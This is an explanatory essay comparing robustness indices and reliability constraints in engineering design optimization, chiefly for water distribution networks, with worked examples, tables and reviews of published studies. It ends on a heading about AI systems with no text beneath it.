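A designer who has no probability distribution for a disturbance can still calculate how strongly performance responds to it. In *Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization Problems*, Augusto, Bennis and Caro (2012) used the largest singular value of the *Jacobian* as a robustness index. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each performance measure changes with each uncertain input. Its largest singular value gives, to a linear approximation, the greatest change in performance that a small disturbance of a given size can cause, so a lower value means a more robust design. The inputs and outputs need common or normalized units, because otherwise the index would change if a pipe's roughness were entered in metres instead of millimetres.

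With one input and one output, the index is the slope of the curve. The single pipe from the previous section has a source 40 metres above the node and loses 16 metres to friction. Friction grows roughly with the square of the flow, so 1 per cent more flow adds about 0.32 metres to the loss. The wider pipe has half the friction, so the same increase in flow adds about 0.16 metres. Its slope is therefore smaller, which correctly indicates that it is less sensitive.

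The slope is inaccurate for large disturbances. If demand on the original pipe rises by 50 per cent, the slope predicts that pressure will drop from 24 metres to 8. Pressure actually drops to 4 metres, because friction loss rises to 2.25 times its former value, or 36 metres. A pipe break changes the network itself, so a slope calculated beforehand contains no information about the effect of the break.

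The index also favours designs with uniformly poor performance, because disturbances barely change it. Augusto and colleagues found this in a test problem with two functions to minimize. When they added the index as a third objective, the search kept clusters of designs far from the original Pareto set, in regions where both functions were nearly flat but had worse values. It kept them because no other design beat them on all three objectives at once. Augusto and colleagues note that having more designs to choose from makes the final decision harder.

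*Multi-objective Robust Optimization using a Post-optimality Sensitivity Analysis Technique* (2014), which applies its method to a floating wind turbine, avoids this by considering only designs that are already Pareto-optimal. For small variations, its index adds the standard deviation of each performance measure to the distance between that measure's average under disturbance and its nominal (undisturbed) value. The average and nominal values differ whenever the response is curved. In the pipe example, if flow varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, average friction is 16.64 metres instead of 16.

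The index divides each sum by the range of that measure along the Pareto front, so that power in watts and thrust in newtons can be compared. The study assumes that the standard deviation and the shift matter equally, and that all performance measures are equally important. A designer who disagrees has to change the weights. Because of the scaling, adding one extreme design to the front widens the range and improves every design's score.

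The study uses a separate index for large variations, such as a big change in wind speed. These move every design's performance far from its nominal value, so the size of the change is little help in choosing a design. The study instead checks whether each design remains feasible in each new environment and how many alternatives outperform it there, and weights the results by the probability of each environment. This is a sensible way to choose among turbines when one must be built. But it measures rank, and the best available design can still perform badly. An engineer who must guarantee 20 metres of pressure needs a limit on the pressure itself.

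### From one node to the whole network

Most of these formulas score one node, so a designer has to combine hundreds of scores into one. Designers usually use the worst node's score, so that good service in the valley can't make up for bad service on the hill, but this ignores all the other nodes. Suppose one network has nine nodes with a safety margin ratio of 4 and one with a ratio of 2, while another has ten nodes at 2.1. The second network scores higher by this rule, but under a normal distribution it has on average nearly eight times as many nodes below the limit at any moment.

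Adding the scores creates the opposite problem. Nine nodes at 5 and one at 0 sum to 45, while ten nodes at 4 sum to 40, so the first network gets the higher total even though one of its neighbourhoods lacks adequate pressure half of the time. In 2013 Jung and colleagues used Giustolisi's index at each node to compare both rules with a compromise that sums the scores of several critical nodes. The compromise limits both problems but requires choosing which nodes are critical and how many to include. To judge a finished design, reporting the worst score and the distribution of the others would avoid much of the difficulty, but an optimization still needs a single number.

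### What should decide the choice

The choice depends mainly on which deviations are harmful. If deviation in either direction is harmful, as it is for a machined part that must fit another, the requirement should limit the standard deviation or the largest swing, in the units of the quantity itself. A separate requirement can then cover the mean. Jung's index and Taguchi's ratios combine the mean and the spread, whereas separate requirements prevent a supplier from meeting the limit on spread by raising the mean.

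If only shortfalls do harm, reliability and the average shortfall together describe that harm better than any measure of total spread. The safety margin ratio takes less computation than reliability and can replace it during a search through thousands of designs, as long as the engineer then simulates the few best candidates to check the lower end of their performance distributions.

The choice also depends on how much the engineer knows about the distribution. Jung and colleagues wanted to avoid specifying a probability distribution for demand, but the mean and standard deviation of pressure also depend on how demand varies, so their index only reduces this difficulty. It requires the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the tail. An engineer who can't justify values for those two is better off listing specific disturbances, such as the break of any one pipe or the highest demand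 on record, and measuring the shortfall under each. The result holds only for the disturbances listed, so the requirement should include the list.

Customers often care about both adequacy and steadiness, in which case one index is not enough. None of the five measures in the table puts design A alone in first place. But requiring a reliability of at least 0.999 rules out C, and requiring a standard deviation of at most 3 metres rules out B, leaving only A.

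## Reliability as a constraint, robustness as an objective: formulating the design problem

Requiring a reliability of at least 0.999 and a standard deviation of at most 3 metres left only design A, but neither requirement included cost. Suppose A costs 12 million, B 11 million and C 13 million. The owner might want the cheapest network that is reliable enough, or want to know how much steadier pressure costs before deciding how much to spend on it. These are different optimization problems, and they lead to different designs.

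In an optimization problem, an engineer chooses quantities such as pipe diameters to make one or more *objectives* as large or as small as possible, subject to *constraints* that every acceptable design must satisfy. *On the Consideration of Uncertainty in Design* (Lelièvre, Beaurepaire et al., 2016) classifies problems by where uncertainty enters. It associates reliability with uncertainty in the constraints and robustness with uncertainty in the objective. The mathematics doesn't require this convention, since a designer can also maximize reliability or put a limit on variation.

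### Five formulations

Let C(x) be the cost of a design x, and let μ(x), σ(x) and R(x) be its mean pressure, standard deviation and reliability.

*Reliability-based design optimization* minimizes the cost C(x) of a design x, subject to the reliability constraint R(x) ≥ p. If no design meets the constraint, the problem has no solution. With p = 0.999, A and B both meet it, and the method selects B because it is cheaper.

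A designer who doesn't want to fix p can minimize C(x) and maximize R(x) together, which gives a Pareto front. Here the front contains only B, because B is the cheapest design and ties with A for the highest reliability. If A's standard deviation were 2.4 metres instead of 2.5, its reliability would rise from 0.9993 to 0.9996 and A would join the front. Even then, A would get credit only for failing less often, not for varying half as much as B.

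In 2014, Jung and colleagues replaced reliability with their robustness index, 1 − σ/μ, as the objective alongside cost. All three designs are on the resulting Pareto front, since both cost and the index increase from B to A to C. But C's reliability of 0.9962 means it spends about 33 hours a year below the limit, compared with 6 hours for A or B. Adding the constraint R(x) ≥ 0.999 removes C.

Variation can also be the constraint. Minimizing C(x) subject to σ(x) ≤ 3 metres selects A, the cheaper of the two designs that qualify. This formulation is dangerous on its own because it ignores mean pressure. It would select a hypothetical fourth design with a mean of 15 metres, a standard deviation of 1 metre and a cost of 8 million, even though that design's pressure would almost never reach 20 metres.

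*Reliability-based robust design* keeps the reliability constraint and makes the mean and the variation of performance separate objectives. Mourelatos and Liang (2004), in *An Efficient Unified Approach for Reliability and Robustness in Engineering Design*, propose a version for several performance measures at once. For the water network, the problem is to maximize μ(x) and minimize σ(x) subject to R(x) ≥ 0.999. The constraint removes C, and both A and B stay on the Pareto front because B has the higher mean and A has the lower spread. Adding a limit of 3 metres on σ leaves only A. Once supply is adequate, a higher mean pressure is a doubtful benefit because it increases leakage, so an engineer may prefer to minimize cost instead. The front is the same here because B is also cheaper.

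| Objectives | Constraints | Designs returned |
|---|---|---|
| Least cost | R ≥ 0.999 | B |
| Least cost, greatest reliability | None | B |
| Least cost, greatest 1 − σ/μ | None | A, B and C |
| Least cost, greatest 1 − σ/μ | R ≥ 0.999 | A and B |
| Least cost | σ ≤ 3 m | A |
| Greatest mean, least σ | R ≥ 0.999 | A and B |
| Greatest mean, least σ | R ≥ 0.999, σ ≤ 3 m | A |

Combined formulations have also spread to topology optimization, which is used to choose where to put material in a structure. According to *Robust reliability-based topology optimization under random-field material model* (2022), earlier work in that field treated robust and reliability-based optimization separately.

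### What a constraint leaves out

Exceeding a constraint's threshold does not improve a design's ranking. If the required reliability is 0.999, designs with reliabilities of 0.9991 and 0.99999 are equally acceptable, and the cheaper one ranks higher even if the difference in cost is tiny.

Libotte, Lobato and colleagues (2021), in *A novel reliability-based robust design multi-objective optimization formulation applied in chemical engineering*, give an example in which treating reliability as a constraint gives up reliability for almost no gain in output. They designed a pair of chemical reactors to maximize the concentration of a product. They measured reliability with the reliability index β, which equals the safety margin ratio when performance is normally distributed. They ran the search 50 times with required values of β from 0.1 to 5. For every requirement below 1.8, it returned a design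 even though another had about the same output and a higher β, because the constraint did not reward reliability above the required value. When they made β a second objective, the search discarded any design if another had about the same output and a higher β.

Solving the problem for a single limit also doesn't show how the cost depends on that limit. An owner who asks for the cheapest design with σ ≤ 3 metres learns only that it costs 12 million. Solving the problem again for other limits shows that the lowest cost is 11 million for any limit of 5 metres or more, 12 million from 2.5 up to 5 metres, and 13 million from 1.5 up to 2.5 metres. No design qualifies below 1.5 metres. An owner who set the limit at 2.4 metres instead of 2.5 would have paid an extra million and received design C, which is less reliable.

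Some solvers report a Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the lowest cost changes as the threshold moves slightly. This rate is useful when design variables can vary continuously. But pipes come in a fixed set of diameters, so the lowest cost of a network changes in jumps, and the engineer has to solve the problem at several thresholds to see where the jumps occur.

A front shows these prices, but an owner choosing among A, B and C still has to decide whether halving the standard deviation is worth a million. A legal minimum settles that decision in advance, so a constraint is the right form for it. The front is more useful for steadiness, where each further improvement may be worth some money but not any amount. An engineer can also compute the front first and then set a constraint at the point where further improvement becomes expensive.

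### Why a weighted sum can miss good designs

A common shortcut is to combine the two objectives into a weighted sum. Suppose the engineer minimizes cost plus k times the standard deviation σ, where k is how many millions the engineer would pay to reduce σ by one metre. B is best if k is below 0.4, A if k is between 0.4 and 1, and C if k is above 1. By varying k, the engineer finds the whole front.

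If A's cost rises to 12.5 million, A still belongs on the front because it is cheaper than C and steadier than B. But it beats B only if k is above 0.6 and beats C only if k is below 0.5, so it is not the best design for any value of k. On a graph of cost against σ, A now lies slightly above the straight line from B to C. Minimising a weighted sum finds only the designs that a straight line can touch from below, so it misses any part of a front that bulges upwards.

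Mourelatos and Liang demonstrate this on a test problem with two design variables. The function to minimize is

f = (x₁ − 4)³ + (x₁ − 3)⁴ + (x₂ − 5)² + 10,

subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6.45 with a required reliability, and with both variables between 1 and 10. Each variable is normally distributed around a mean that the designer chooses, with a standard deviation of 0.4. They measure variation by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of f, because a standard deviation doesn't show whether a distribution is lopsided. (For a normal distribution, this distance is 3.29σ, so the two measures rank designs identically.)

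The design with the lowest mean has f = 5.47 and a spread of 9.25. The steadiest design has a spread of 2.90, but its f is 10.18, which is 86 per cent higher. A continuous range of compromises lies between them. When Mourelatos and Liang used a weighted sum and raised the weight on the mean from 0 to 0.45, the solution hardly moved from the steadiest design. At 0.46 it jumped almost to the lowest-mean design. The weighted sum produced no design with an f between 1.003 and 1.82 times the minimum, a gap that covers about 95 per cent of the range between the two designs.

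Their alternative is *preference aggregation*. The designer first rates each objective on a scale from 0, unacceptable, to 1, fully satisfactory, and then combines the two ratings h₁ and h₂ as

h = ((w₁h₁ˢ + w₂h₂ˢ)/(w₁ + w₂))^(1/s).

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each objective, and s controls how far a good rating on one can compensate for a bad rating on the other. With s = 1, h is a weighted average, with the weakness just described. As s falls towards minus infinity, h approaches the lower of the two ratings. Choosing the design with the highest lower rating does select design A at 12.5 million. For each objective, the best value among the three designs is rated 1 and the worst 0. A then gets 0.25 for cost and 0.71 for steadiness, so its lower rating is 0.25, while B and C each get a 1 and a 0.

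Each design on a front has some combination of weights and s that selects it, but for any fixed s, some fronts contain designs that no weights can select. Mourelatos and Liang fixed s at −1 in their examples, and their result for the test problem has a gap from 1.00 to 1.45 times the lowest f, or about half of the range. One design in this gap, x₁ = 2.45 and x₂ = 5.70, just meets the same reliability constraint and has an f of 1.25 times the minimum.

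A simpler remedy is to minimize one objective while limiting the other, and to repeat this for a series of limits. With σ ≤ 3 metres, the cheapest design is A whether it costs 12 or 12.5 million. Every design on a front is the solution for some limit, whatever the front's shape. However, each limit requires solving a separate problem, and the number of problems multiplies with each added objective. Evolutionary searches avoid this by developing the whole front in one run.

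### Searching for designs

The computation usually has two nested loops. An outer search proposes designs, and an inner calculation estimates how each one performs under disturbance. The steps below use a genetic algorithm for the outer search and random sampling for the inner calculation.

1. Generate a population of, say, 100 networks with randomly chosen pipe diameters.
2. For each network, draw 1,000 combinations of demand and roughness and calculate the pressure at every node for each combination.
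3. From these pressures, calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the share of cases that meet the limit.
4. Rank the networks. With one objective, rank them by cost plus a large penalty for violating a constraint. With several, put the networks that no other network beats on every objective at the top.
5. Combine the diameters of high-ranking networks, change a few at random, and return to step 2 with the new population.

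After 200 rounds the computer has solved the hydraulic equations 20 million times, and the estimates are still rough. If a network fails with probability 0.001, the standard error of an estimate from 1,000 cases is also about 0.001. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes about 100,000 cases for each network.

Sampling error also biases the search. A network that fails with probability 0.003 has a 20 per cent chance of failing at most once in 1,000 cases, and so of seeming to meet a reliability requirement of 0.999. Such a network is often cheaper than one that does meet the requirement, so a search through thousands of networks will tend to select those that passed by chance. Simulating the final candidates again with fresh samples identifies them.

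The *first-order reliability method* needs far fewer calculations. It rescales the uncertain inputs into independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then searches the combinations at which the system just fails for the one closest to average conditions. The distance from average conditions to this point, in standard deviations, is the reliability index β, and the estimated probability of failure is Φ(−β).

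The single pipe loses 16 of its source's 40 metres to friction and fails when pressure drops below 20, so failure requires friction to rise by a quarter. We assume that friction is proportional to roughness and to the square of the flow, and that roughness and flow vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The failure point closest to average conditions has flow 9.2 per cent above average and roughness 4.8 per cent above, or 1.84 and 0.96 standard deviations. Its distance from the average is √(1.84² + 0.96²) = 2.08 standard deviations, which gives a failure probability of about 0.019. Finding this point takes perhaps a few dozen calculations.

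The estimate is exact if the boundary between success and failure is a straight line (or a flat surface, with more inputs). It can be poor if the boundary bends sharply or if the system can fail in several unrelated ways. Each node of a network also has its own boundary, so each needs a separate search.

Designers who only need to know whether a design meets a required β can use an inverse method, which fixes the distance at β and searches for the worst performance at that distance. If that performance is acceptable, the design meets the requirement. Libotte and colleagues use this method inside an evolutionary search. Mourelatos and Liang replace the inner search with the mathematical conditions its solution would satisfy, so a single search can find the design. They also estimate each percentile of performance with one extra evaluation, provided the slopes of the performance function are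 already known.

### What steadiness costs in the test problems

Mourelatos and Liang's second example is a beam 100 inches long, fixed at one end and loaded at the other. The objectives are to minimize its cross-section, and therefore its weight, and to minimize the variation in how far its tip moves. The constraint is that the material must not yield, with a required β of 3.

The lightest beam that satisfies the constraint has a cross-section of 11.3 square inches, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of its tip displacement are 0.84 inches apart. Using 25 per cent more material reduces this spread by 42 per cent, and using 79 per cent more reduces it by 75 per cent. The beam with the smallest spread uses 121 per cent more material, for a reduction of 83 per cent. It measures 5 inches by 5, the largest size the problem allows, so if variation were the only objective, the size limit would determine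 the design.

The reliability constraint affects the result only near the lightest beam. Elsewhere, the material that makes the tip steadier also makes the beam stronger, and so more reliable, than required. A beam that only just meets the reliability requirement has nearly six times the lowest attainable spread. In the mathematical test problem, by contrast, the constraint stays active along most of the front, so reducing variation adds little or no reliability.

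Libotte and colleagues instead measured robustness by changing the design variables at random, by up to a chosen percentage δ (the noise level), and averaging the objective over 50 such changes. They also checked the reliability constraints under these changes. One of their examples is a chain of three heat exchangers, where a larger total area means a higher cost. The table gives the smallest total area they found, in square feet.

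| Noise level δ | Area with β between 0.1 and 0.2 | Area with β of about 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,226 | 10,653 |
| 5% | 8,273 | 11,814 |
| 10% | 9,247 | 13,627 |

Without noise, raising the reliability from about 0.54 to 0.999 takes 47 per cent more area. At the higher reliability, allowing for 10 per cent noise adds another 28 per cent. The effect of noise varies between problems. In another example, which mixes two catalysts along a reactor, 20 per cent noise reduces the output only from 0.0476 to 0.0474 at a similar β.

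The noise level is not a robustness index in the sense used here, because it does not limit how much any measure of performance varies. Averaging over random changes penalizes a design on a sharp peak of performance, but increases and decreases of equal size cancel out. The total heat exchanger area is the sum of three design variables, so random changes in both directions do not change its average. The extra area must therefore come from keeping the altered designs within the constraints, which makes it an additional safety margin.

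Libotte and colleagues conclude that robustness and reliability conflict. In the reactor problem, for example, a design that tolerates more noise at the same output has a lower β, because increasing either margin reduces output. They decided against making δ a third objective because the front would become a surface, which is harder to read.

### Scoring a whole network

The rule for combining nodal scores into one number also affects how the optimizer allocates money across the network. Jung and colleagues (2013) compared three such rules (the lowest score, the sum over all nodes and the sum over critical nodes) by optimizing three benchmark networks for low cost and high robustness.

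Suppose three nodes have scores of 2, 3 and 5, and raising the score by 1 costs 3 million at the first node, 2 million at the second and 1 million at the third. The owner has 3 million to spend. Maximizing the lowest score means spending it all on the first node, which gives 3, 3 and 5. Maximizing the sum means spending it all on the third node, where improvement is cheapest, which gives 2, 3 and 8, although that node already had the highest score. If the first two nodes count as critical, maximizing their sum gives 2, 4.5 and 5. This avoids spending money on the node that needs it least, but service doesn't improve for the customers at the first node, who are served worst.

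Jung and colleagues scored each node by the safety margin ratio. If pressure is normally distributed, weighing cost against the lowest score is therefore equivalent to weighing cost against reliability, and would return only B from designs A, B and C.

### Dependence on the target and the assumed distributions

In *Robust formulation for Reliability-based design optimization of structures*, Saad, Chateauneuf and Raphael (2017) criticize reliability-based optimization because it does not reflect how well a structure copes with large variations in the data, unforeseen loads or deterioration. They argue that earlier formulations that add a reliability constraint to a robust objective have the same faults. The result can still depend heavily on the chosen reliability target and the assumed distributions, and a rigid target can make a design needlessly conservative.

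They explain the last point through total cost, which is the cost of building plus the cost of a failure times its probability. Allowing a higher probability of failure makes the structure cheaper to build but raises the expected cost of failure, so the total is lowest at some intermediate probability. A target looser than this has no effect, but a stricter one raises the total cost above its minimum, and where the cost curve is steep, a small change in the target changes the cost a lot. In their example of a steel truss with a permitted failure probability of 0.0001, the constraint determined the design whenever a failure cost less than 10,000 times as much as the structure, so an owner facing a loss of 10 times the building cost would get the same truss as one facing a loss of 1,000 times.

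The water designs are sensitive to the assumed standard deviations too. A and B have a safety margin ratio of 3.2, and a reliability of 0.999 requires 3.09 under the normal assumption. If both standard deviations were 4 per cent larger, neither design would qualify, and every formulation in the first table with the constraint R ≥ 0.999 would return no design. The front for cost and 1 − σ/μ would still contain all three designs.

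Saad and colleagues propose minimizing a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of total cost. They also propose replacing the reliability target with a limit on the variation of the safety margin, the amount by which strength exceeds load. The limit requires the mean margin to be at least a given number of standard deviations above zero. This number is the safety margin ratio, so the limit is equivalent to a reliability target when the margin is normally distributed. The designer still has to choose this number, and the weighted sum can still miss parts of the Pareto front.

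For strict targets, they report that their truss costs 7 per cent less than the conventional design at the same reliability. It is hard to credit the formulation with this saving, because the conventional method minimises cost at that reliability and could have chosen the same truss. Unless the two calculations define cost or failure probability differently, the conventional search must have failed to find the cheapest design.

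Libotte and colleagues' approach better addresses the complaint about targets, because treating β as an objective lets the designer see how each level of reliability affects the other objectives before choosing one. The complaint about distributions remains, because every β on their heat-exchanger front depends on the assumption that eight physical constants are independent and normally distributed with a coefficient of variation of 5 per cent.

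Another approach, *robust optimization*, can work without probability distributions. The designer specifies a set of possible conditions, such as every demand within 20 per cent of the forecast, and requires the network to work under all of them. *Least-cost robust design optimization of water distribution systems under multiple loading* (2016) does this for pipes, pumps and tanks, and solves the problem for several sizes of the set to show how cost rises with protection. Choosing the size of the set is as much a matter of judgement as choosing a reliability target. *Robust design of a real-life water distribution network under different demand scenarios* instead uses a list of demand scenarios and lets the designer choose a degree of risk aversion after seeing the trade-off between cost and performance.

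Whichever formulation an engineer uses, repeating it with different assumptions is an easy check, and the steadier design does not always do better. If mean pressure were half a metre lower than planned, A's safety margin ratio would drop to 3.0, below the requirement, while B's would drop only to 3.1 and still meet it.

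## Testing the finished design under disturbances it was not designed for

Shifting an assumed mean or standard deviation tests a design against errors in the forecast of demand and roughness, but not against a broken main. A design's reliability and standard deviation usually both come from simulated cases in which demand and roughness vary but every pipe stays intact, so neither figure reflects how the design performs when a pipe breaks.

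An engineer can add breaks to the simulation, but each addition multiplies the computing time, and some other disturbance will always be missing. Another approach is to leave certain disturbances out of the optimization and then test the finished designs against them. If designs chosen by one criterion perform better in this test than equally expensive designs chosen by another, that is some reason to expect the first criterion to help with disturbances that nobody listed. The test loses its value once the engineer revises a design in response to the results, because the held-back disturbances are then part of the design process.

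### Pipe breaks and fires in Anytown

In their 2014 paper, Jung and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Anytown, an invented town whose water network researchers have used since the 1980s to compare design methods. They optimized only the pipe sizes in one version of the problem, and both pipe sizes and pumps in the other. For each version, they used a genetic algorithm to find two sets of designs, one trading cost against reliability and the other cost against their index, 1 − σ/μ.

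They then subjected the designs to pipe breaks and fire flows (the large extra flows that firefighters draw from hydrants), neither of which the optimization had included. Jung and colleagues had already used *system hydraulic availability* to compare finished Anytown designs in 2012, and it is also a keyword of the 2014 paper. In engineering, availability usually means the share of time that a system works, and for water networks it accounts for pipes being out of service.

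*Robustness and Water Distribution System* reports that the designs optimized for the index performed better under both disturbances. They also had a layout that engineers would recognize as sound, with large mains running across the centre of each pressure zone and small pipes branching off them.

The abstract of the 2014 paper and the 2019 review report only the direction of this result, without costs or effect sizes. The missing costs matter more because larger pipes help during a break whichever criterion led the optimizer to choose them. The result therefore favours the index only if the compared designs cost about the same. Two Pareto fronts make such a comparison possible, but the index could still produce better designs at high budgets and worse ones at low budgets.

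### Sixteen networks

The group's next study, *Linear Model for Estimating Water Distribution System Reliability* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2016), calculated eight measures for each of 16 networks without optimizing them. It is the source of the −0.06 correlation between robustness and reliability. The networks differed in size, layout, topography and number of sources. Two of the measures scored reliability under varying demand and roughness, and two scored robustness. Three scored service after a single pipe failure, each for a different number of valves, and one scored service after an earthquake, when many pipes fail at once.

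Valves matter because a repair crew has to shut off the water around a break. If every pipe has a valve at both ends, the crew can isolate just the broken pipe, but with fewer valves it must also cut off neighbouring pipes and their customers. The review reports correlations only for the fully valved case, under the name "availability".

| Robustness measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
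| Lowest nodal index | Lowest nodal reliability | −0.06 |
| Lowest nodal index | Availability after one pipe failure | 0.82 |
| Average nodal index, weighted by demand | Availability after one pipe failure | 0.85 |
| Lowest nodal index | Earthquake reliability (correlation of ranks) | 0.89 |

(The review's introduction states that robustness correlates weakly with availability as well, which its own figures contradict.)

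Availability after a pipe failure is close to reliability in the sense used here, since both concern adequate service, though under different disturbances. The index therefore seems to indicate how well a network maintains service when pipes break, but almost nothing about its reliability under the ordinary changes in demand and roughness from which the index is calculated.

The review does not report how well reliability predicts availability, but the correlations it does report set an upper limit. Across the same networks, the index correlates at −0.06 with reliability and at 0.82 with availability. If these are ordinary linear correlations, reliability and availability cannot correlate at more than 0.52, so the index predicted availability better than reliability did in this sample.

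The correlation of 0.82 comes from only 16 networks, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.94. Reliability may also be a better predictor than it appears here. If the worst-served node in most of these networks has a reliability close to 1, the networks differ too little on that measure for it to predict much.

Pipe size could account for the strong correlations, since larger pipes both steady the pressure and help after a break. If average pipe size correlated at 0.9 with both the index and availability, the index and availability would correlate at 0.81 even if nothing else connected them. The 2016 study recorded each network's average pipe diameter, so its data would allow a comparison among networks with similar pipes, but the review doesn't report one.

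The index can still give a quick estimate of how an existing network would cope with breaks, even if pipe size explains the whole correlation. But someone with a fixed budget needs to know whether the index leads to a better use of the same money, and a correlation across networks of different cost can't establish that.

### Spare capacity as a likely explanation

The physics of friction suggests why steadiness and tolerance of breaks might go together, but this explanation is an inference rather than a finding of these studies.

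*Improving the rapidity of responses to pipe burst in water distribution systems* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014) describes how water escaping through a burst increases the flow in the pipes, which increases friction losses and lowers pressure at the taps. Once a crew isolates the broken pipe, the remaining pipes carry its share of the flow, which increases friction again. A surge in ordinary demand lowers pressure in the same way. A network with low friction losses should therefore be less sensitive to all these disturbances.

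Suppose two identical pipes supply a node from a source 40 metres above it. Friction reduces the pressure by 16 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so the mean pressure is 24 metres. The owner wants 36 metres. Raising the source by 12 metres would achieve this, and so would making both pipes 32 per cent wider, which would cut friction to a quarter. The third column shows another option, a single very wide pipe with the same total friction as the two wider pipes.

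| | Raised source | Two wider pipes | One very wide pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure (m) | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Standard deviation (m) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − σ/μ | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Pressure when a fire adds 50% to the flow (m) | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Pressure with one pipe out of service (m) | Cannot meet full demand | 24 | No supply |

With a limit of 20 metres, all three designs have a reliability of practically 1 under ordinary demand, so reliability doesn't distinguish them. The index correctly ranks the raised source below the two wider pipes. With the raised source, a fire brings pressure below the limit. If one pipe breaks, the other must carry twice its usual flow, which quadruples the friction loss to 64 metres, more than the 52 metres the source provides. The wider pipes lose only 16 metres in the same situation and still deliver 24 metres.

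But the index gives the single pipe the same score as the pair, although one break in it cuts off the supply completely. Spare capacity helps after a break only if the water has another route, and the index is calculated with every pipe intact, so a second route doesn't raise the score. An optimizer that weighs cost against the index would choose the single pipe if it costs less than two pipes that are each about a quarter narrower, which it normally does.

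This problem is less serious in Anytown, where the layout was fixed and the optimizer chose only sizes and pumps. It could be serious when the optimizer also chooses the layout. In a 2018 study that the review describes, Jung and Kim used a genetic algorithm to choose which links of a large grid would get a pipe and how wide each pipe would be. They compared designs optimized for the robustness index, for reliability, and for two measures of how densely the pipes connect.

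The index produced the most sensible layouts of the four, with pipe sizes decreasing smoothly from the source towards the customers. Two transmission mains ran through the centre of the grid, and the optimizer added small distribution pipes to them as the budget grew. Calling these layouts sensible is a judgement about whether they look like good engineering. The review does not report that Jung and Kim tested the designs by breaking pipes, which would show whether the index had left some districts with a single route.

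Jung and Kim are both authors of the Anytown paper, the correlation study, the layout study and the review that summarizes them. The support for the index therefore comes almost entirely from the people who proposed it, though this doesn't make the results wrong. A useful next study would come from another group, compare designs of equal cost, and publish the pressure at each node after each break.

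Designers still need to test finished designs directly for breaks. Breaks are common and easy to simulate, and the test would eliminate designs like the single pipe.

### When nobody can assign probabilities

Planners can simulate every case in which one pipe breaks, but they can't list every condition the system might face in 50 years, and often there are no agreed probabilities for those conditions. They call this *deep uncertainty*. *Robustness Metrics* (2018), by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, which outcomes matter most, or how outside conditions might change. Planners can still describe many plausible futures, called scenarios, without ranking them by likelihood.

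A robustness measure then summarizes how a plan performs across the scenarios. McPhail and colleagues break the calculation into three steps. The planner first converts each scenario's performance into a usable form, then selects which scenarios to count (all of them, or only the worst), and combines the results into one number, such as the mean or the variance.

The first step can leave performance as it is or convert it in one of two ways. One is to calculate *regret*, the gap between a plan's performance in a scenario and that of the best available plan in the same scenario. Planners often choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The other way is to record only whether performance is acceptable, which gives the share of scenarios in which a plan meets its requirements. This is one of a family of *satisficing* measures, named after Herbert Simon's observation that decision makers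 often look for an option that is good enough rather than the best.

The table gives the pressure in metres at the worst-served node for three invented plans. The limit is again 20 metres.

| Scenario or measure | Plan D | Plan E | Plan F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand as forecast | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| Demand well above forecast | 30 | 27 | 19 |
| A main breaks | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| A main breaks during a fire | 10 | 17 | 18 |
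| Share of scenarios at or above the limit | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| Largest regret (m) | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| Standard deviation across scenarios (m) | 9.8 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

Plan D meets the limit most often, plan E has the smallest regret, and plan F's performance varies least. Plan F also has the best worst case, even though it never meets the limit.

A weakness of regret is that it depends on which plans are compared. Suppose plan G delivers 45 metres if demand is as forecast and 5 metres in every other scenario. Nobody would choose G, but adding it raises E's largest regret from 6 metres to 15 and D's only from 8 to 9, so D now looks better than E. Regret also measures a plan only against the others. F has no regret when a main breaks during a fire, because the other plans do even worse, but its customers still lack adequate pressure.

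Regret is easier to justify when it is measured in money. The 2019 review describes planning methods that define regret as the difference between the cost of a compromise plan and the cost of the best plan for a given future. Building in two or three stages reduces regret, because planners can adjust each stage to what they have learned. The review also warns against minimizing the variation in total cost for its own sake, since a planner can narrow the cost gap between scenarios by building things nobody needs.

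*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* classifies robustness methods by how the planner generates candidate plans, samples possible futures, measures robustness, and identifies the most important uncertainties. Herman and colleagues varied these choices in a study of urban water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina and found that different choices led to substantially different plans.

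*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) describes this case in detail. The plans specified when each utility should restrict water use or buy water from its neighbours, and how much revenue it should set aside or spend on insurance against drought losses. The utilities wanted reservoir storage to stay above 20 per cent of capacity in more than 99 per cent of years, restrictions in fewer than 20 per cent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 per cent. Herman and colleagues compared two regret-based measures with two satisficing measures. Only the satisficing measure that combined several requirements led to a plan that met all three.

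This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a measure that scores plans against the utilities' requirements has a built-in advantage when the test is whether the chosen plan meets those requirements. It still shows that a planner who knows the requirements should use them in the measure, instead of hoping that a general measure of robustness will lead to the same plan.

The rate of demand growth had more effect than hydrology on whether plans succeeded, so a planner who varied only the climate and river flows could have missed the main cause of failure. Reed and Herman also found that searching for plans gave more robust results than choosing among a few plans specified in advance, which tend to resemble current practice.

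*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures of robustness on a different problem, the transition of the European energy system. It finds that reporting the mean and the spread across scenarios separately is most informative, because planners can then see how much average performance they give up for steadiness. Reporting both in the table would show that F is steady but inadequate.

The share of scenarios in which a plan meets the requirements is a pass rate, although planners call it robustness. If every scenario were equally likely, it would equal reliability. Planners use it to avoid assigning probabilities, but counting each scenario once ranks plans the same way as assuming equal probabilities. The score therefore depends on which scenarios are included. Adding four mild scenarios that plan D passes would raise its score from 3/4 to 7/8 without any change to the plan.

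Like a reliability figure, the share does not measure severity or variation. D has the highest share of the three plans, so a planner who chooses the most "robust" plan by this measure would choose D, even though its performance varies the most.

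## What a pass rate says about variation in an AI system

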